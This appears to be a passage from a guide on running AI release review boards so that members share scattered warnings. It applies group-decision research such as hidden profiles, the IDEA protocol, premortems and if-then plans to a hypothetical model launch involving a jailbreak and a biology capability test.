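The 0.9 is an assumption. Even if it is right, the board misses at least one of the four warnings in about a third of its reviews. Having two people know each fact would help more than further reminders. If each person has a 0.9 chance of writing it down, the fact is written down 99% of the time, and all four facts are written down 96% of the time (0.99⁴).

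### Estimates, discussion and premortem

On Tuesday, the reviewers read the sheet and privately answer one question: "Of the red team's next 100 attempts to get usable help with a dangerous experiment, across every product in the launch, how many will succeed?" The company's limit is 10. The facilitator asks for a number instead of a preferred option because Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learn their colleagues' preferences early pay less attention to the facts.

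The question format comes from the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes its use in forecasting events on the Great Barrier Reef. Participants gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The researchers then rescaled each range to 80% confidence to make the ranges comparable. Suppose the red-teamer's best guess is 12, with a range of 6 to 21 and 60% confidence. Each endpoint's distance from the best guess is multiplied by 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33, so the low end becomes 12 − 6 × 1.33 = 4 and the high end becomes 12 + 9 × 1.33 = 24.

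The four best guesses, 5, 12, 6 and 9, average 8, which is within the limit. The reviewers have read all the warnings, but nobody has checked them or worked out what they imply together.

The group meets on Wednesday, and the facilitator starts with the four marked facts, allowing seven minutes for each. The reviewer who submitted a fact shows the record, and someone else says what would follow if the fact is true. When the biologist shows the log of the stopped test, the training researcher works out the 59 and sees that the skipped step now matters.

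After this, with twelve minutes left, the facilitator shows the four estimates for the first time, without names, and asks for the reasons behind the highest and the lowest. The facilitator in Hemming and colleagues' study did the same by email, and some of the replies revealed simple mistakes. One participant had typed 60 starfish instead of 0.6, and another had put the reef near the wrong town. In that study, pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved both.

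The facilitator then runs the premortem. McDermott, who learned the method from Klein and works at the research organisation MITRE, gives people two minutes to write down specific reasons for the failure, then goes round the room and accepts only new ones. A facilitator learns very little from silence after asking "Any concerns?", because people may keep their doubts to themselves. McDermott describes a class in 2022 in which Klein handed out an agenda with odd features and asked for comments. Nobody commented, but when he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, many people raised their hands, including McDermott.

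McDermott ends with two minutes on how to prevent the failure, but a review board should leave this part until after the second estimates. In the influenza experiment that Collins describes, confidence in the plan rose the most in the premortem group once people had written down solutions, and the solutions may not have justified the rise. Imagining a disaster in detail could also push estimates too high, so the reviewers take a ten-minute break and then answer the same question about 100 attempts, which has little to do with how vividly they imagined the disaster.

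The second estimates are 12, 20, 14 and 18. Their average is 16, twice the first average and above the limit. All four estimates could still be wrong, but the red team can make the 100 attempts in a couple of days, and the estimates show that the result is worth waiting for.

### The vote and the executive's answer

Before voting, each member writes down this plan: "When we take out the ballots, we will go over the advantages of the options we don't prefer." The wording closely follows *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems* (Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer, 2014). In one experiment, 51 students read a scripted discussion that contained every fact about three job applicants. Of those who had made the plan, 48% chose the best applicant, compared with 18% of those given the same advice without the "when" clause.

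With real groups, the plan raised the success rate only from 0 of 42 decisions to 5 of 42. The groups had at most six minutes for each decision and left about half the facts out of the discussion. So a board needs both the fact sheet and something like the plan. If a good decision needs all four warnings, and a board that has heard them does only as well as the students without a plan, the board succeeds 12% of the time (0.66 × 0.18). If it does as well as the students with the plan, it succeeds 32% of the time (0.66 × 0.48).

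The reviewers then rank the three options and type a reason, and nobody sees the ballots until all four are in. On Monday, all four would have voted for full release. Now three of them put vetted customers first, without the browser extension. The training researcher prefers a delay and writes half a page for the executive:

> The biology score can't support any release. I expect the model to solve at least 60 of 100 tasks once the test is complete and includes failed experiments. A score below 50 would change my mind.

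The executive follows the majority but has to answer this in writing. She agrees to run the full test, including the missing step, before adding any customers, and to withdraw the model if it scores 60 or more.

### Running it as a red-team workshop

A workshop should produce a long list of risks and has no release decision to make, so it can skip steps 4, 7, 8 and 9. Twelve people would do better as two separate groups than as one. Potts and colleagues ran two workshops on the same clinic, each with five people from the same mix of jobs. The two-hour workshop found 61 risks, and the six-hour one, which also scored the risks, found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on either list were on the other, so a merged list would have had about a hundred.

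The workshops used different methods as well as different people, so it isn't clear why the lists differed. But the same two facilitators ran both, which should have made the lists more alike. For a developer with twelve people and one day, two short workshops whose participants don't confer seem better than one long one. Neither list overlapped much with the risks the clinic already knew from investigating incidents and interviewing staff, so the facilitator should add known risks at the end.

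The shorter workshop used prompts that would suit reviews of AI systems. The facilitators had a diagram of everything the clinic's staff did and asked what would happen if each step went wrong, for example if nobody obtained the list of patients. A red team could draw the path from a user's request to the model's action and ask what happens if the filter receives only half of the message, or if the monitor gets it an hour late. People should still write down their own answers before anyone speaks.

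Each room needs about 90 minutes for writing, reading out, clarifying and ranking, and another 20 minutes for a premortem. McMillan and colleagues note that organisers usually group people of similar status, because those with less power may not contradict those with more. So the managers could go in one room and the testers in the other.

If the developer also wants to rank the hazards, it could copy the procedure in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a 2025 exercise on AI and the military. Its 33 participants submitted issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. The organisers kept the scores anonymous and didn't seek consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the same sequence. These exercises show that busy experts will complete such a process, but not that it ranks hazards correctly.

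### When the decision can't wait

Suppose that the jailbreak turns up on a public forum a week after launch, and the company has half an hour to decide whether to switch the model off. The hazard lists, the estimates and the premortem have to go. A short version would look like this:

1. For five minutes, everyone types what they know that the others may not.
2. For five minutes, everyone reads all the entries.
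3. For twelve minutes, they discuss the entries that only one person submitted.
4. For three minutes, they vote at the same time and give a one-line reason.
5. For five minutes, the executive reads the reasons and decides.

If the reviewers run out of time, the company switches the model off. It should set this default beforehand, since nobody will have time to argue about it on the day.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Kelly and Karau, hurrying harmed groups whose members leaned slightly towards the wrong drug, and possibly helped those who leaned strongly towards it. Bowman suspected that the hurried groups had tried harder because the experimenters had asked them to imagine reporting to the company's president. In his own experiment, which tested only strong preferences for the wrong choice, groups with more time did better. *Time Pressure Affects Process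 and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), on the same experiment, reports that the extra time helped most when members had their sheets in front of them.

This is a reason to keep the written facts when cutting everything else. *Is a Meeting Worth the Time?* also recommends collecting information privately when meetings are short of time. If typing a hurried line gives each person a 0.7 chance of mentioning their warning, all four warnings are mentioned only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). But at least one is mentioned 99% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴), compared with 76% in ordinary talk, where each person's chance is 0.3. One good warning is usually enough to justify switching a model off for the night, but switching it back on should wait for the full procedure.

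### Secrets, repetition and going through the motions

Some facts can't go on a sheet that everyone reads. The red-teamer may not be allowed to share a working jailbreak, and an outside virologist may not be allowed to know about the browser extension. The facilitator can list what the fact implies and leave out the sensitive details: "A jailbreak exists, it worked three times out of three, and the filter doesn't catch it." At least two people with clearance should read the original record, because Lightle and colleagues found that groups rarely correct a mistake in a fact that only one member knows. If even the implication is secret, the facilitator should note on the sheet that a fact is missing and which hazard it concerns, so that the executive can ask for it.

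Written warnings could also come up in a lawsuit, and reviewers who worry about this will write less. Executives can reduce the worry by stating in writing that failing to record a warning is worse than creating a record that might be used against the company.

Repeating the procedure won't necessarily make a board better at it. Thürmer and colleagues gave each group three hidden profiles, and no group solved more than one. The groups found out only at the end whether they had been right, so they had little to learn from. A review board usually gets little feedback too, but after six months it can check the predictions in the dissents and the estimates of successful attacks against what happened.

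A board that reviews every minor update will also spend less time on each one. Thürmer and colleagues describe a study by Gigone and Hastie in which groups graded one student after another and spent very little time on each. Discussing a fact made no difference to the grade. It would be better to keep the full procedure for a few major decisions a year and use the short version for the rest.

A board can follow every step of a review without noticing that it has reviewed little. Thürmer's comparison groups wrote down twice that they would go over the advantages of the other options, yet they revisited only 20% of the relevant facts raised in their discussion. Even groups with the if-then plan revisited only 31%. Klocke (2007) tested two exercises that made groups discuss more information and favour their own preferences less, but the groups' decisions were no better. A complete fact sheet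 and full minutes are therefore weak evidence that a review went well.

A company could check whether reviewers share warnings by giving one reviewer a made-up warning before some of its real reviews, much as security teams send staff fake phishing emails. The facilitator would reveal that the warning was made up before the second estimates. If reviewers really share warnings 90% of the time, they would share six or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time, so a company that saw six would have strong evidence that the true rate was lower. But a drill tests only whether reviewers share a warning they have been given, and too many drills will annoy people.

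### A trial with planted facts

To find out whether the procedure improves decisions, a developer needs cases with known answers. It could rewrite some of its old release reviews, divide the facts among staff who weren't involved, and compare the procedure with an ordinary meeting. Thürmer and colleagues' materials provide a pattern for groups of three. Here it is with release options in place of their job applicants, giving the number of facts for, neutral and against each option:

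| | Vetted customers (the right answer) | Delay | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows | 0 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 0 / 3 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
| Only one member knows | 9 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 6 |
| What each member sees | 3 / 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 / 3 | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| The complete set | 9 / 3 / 3 | 6 / 6 / 3 | 6 / 3 / 6 |

Each of the three members sees 27 of the 45 facts, and full release looks best to all of them. Before the trial, the developer should give all 45 facts to other groups and check that most choose the right answer. In Thürmer's pilot, 20 of 25 did.

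If caution is the right answer in every case, a procedure that only makes people nervous will do best in the trial. So the hidden facts should favour release in some cases. For example, one reviewer might know that the most alarming test result came from a bug. Each group should also get one case in which everybody's facts already support the right answer, to check that the procedure doesn't lead people away from it. The planners in Thürmer's study chose correctly in all 14 such cases.

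The facts should be somewhat hard to find. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000) showed each of three medical staff a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient, and in half the cases the crucial detail was on only one tape. A developer could give each reviewer a folder of logs. One folder should contain a mistaken summary alongside the correct raw record, to see whether anyone checks one against the other.

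The ordinary groups need the same total working time as the others, or the trial may only show that 18 hours of work produce better results than seven. People who don't know which format a group used should count the planted facts each group brought up, and the developer should record each group's decision, estimates and hours.

The count of facts needs few groups, because a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 would be obvious with ten groups in each format. Decisions need more. Suppose that ordinary meetings get 20% of the cases right and the procedure gets 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the trial needs this many decisions in each format:

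(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 36

Twelve groups with three hidden-profile cases each would provide 36 decisions, but decisions by the same group tend to resemble one another, so 18 groups in each format would be safer. That would take 108 people, which is a lot for one company. Several developers could share the cases and pool their results, since the models in the cases are fictional and sharing them would reveal no secrets.

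With another 54 people, the trial could include a third format, in which groups fill in the fact sheet and then hold an ordinary meeting. If these groups do as well as those that follow all nine steps, the company can drop most of the other steps.
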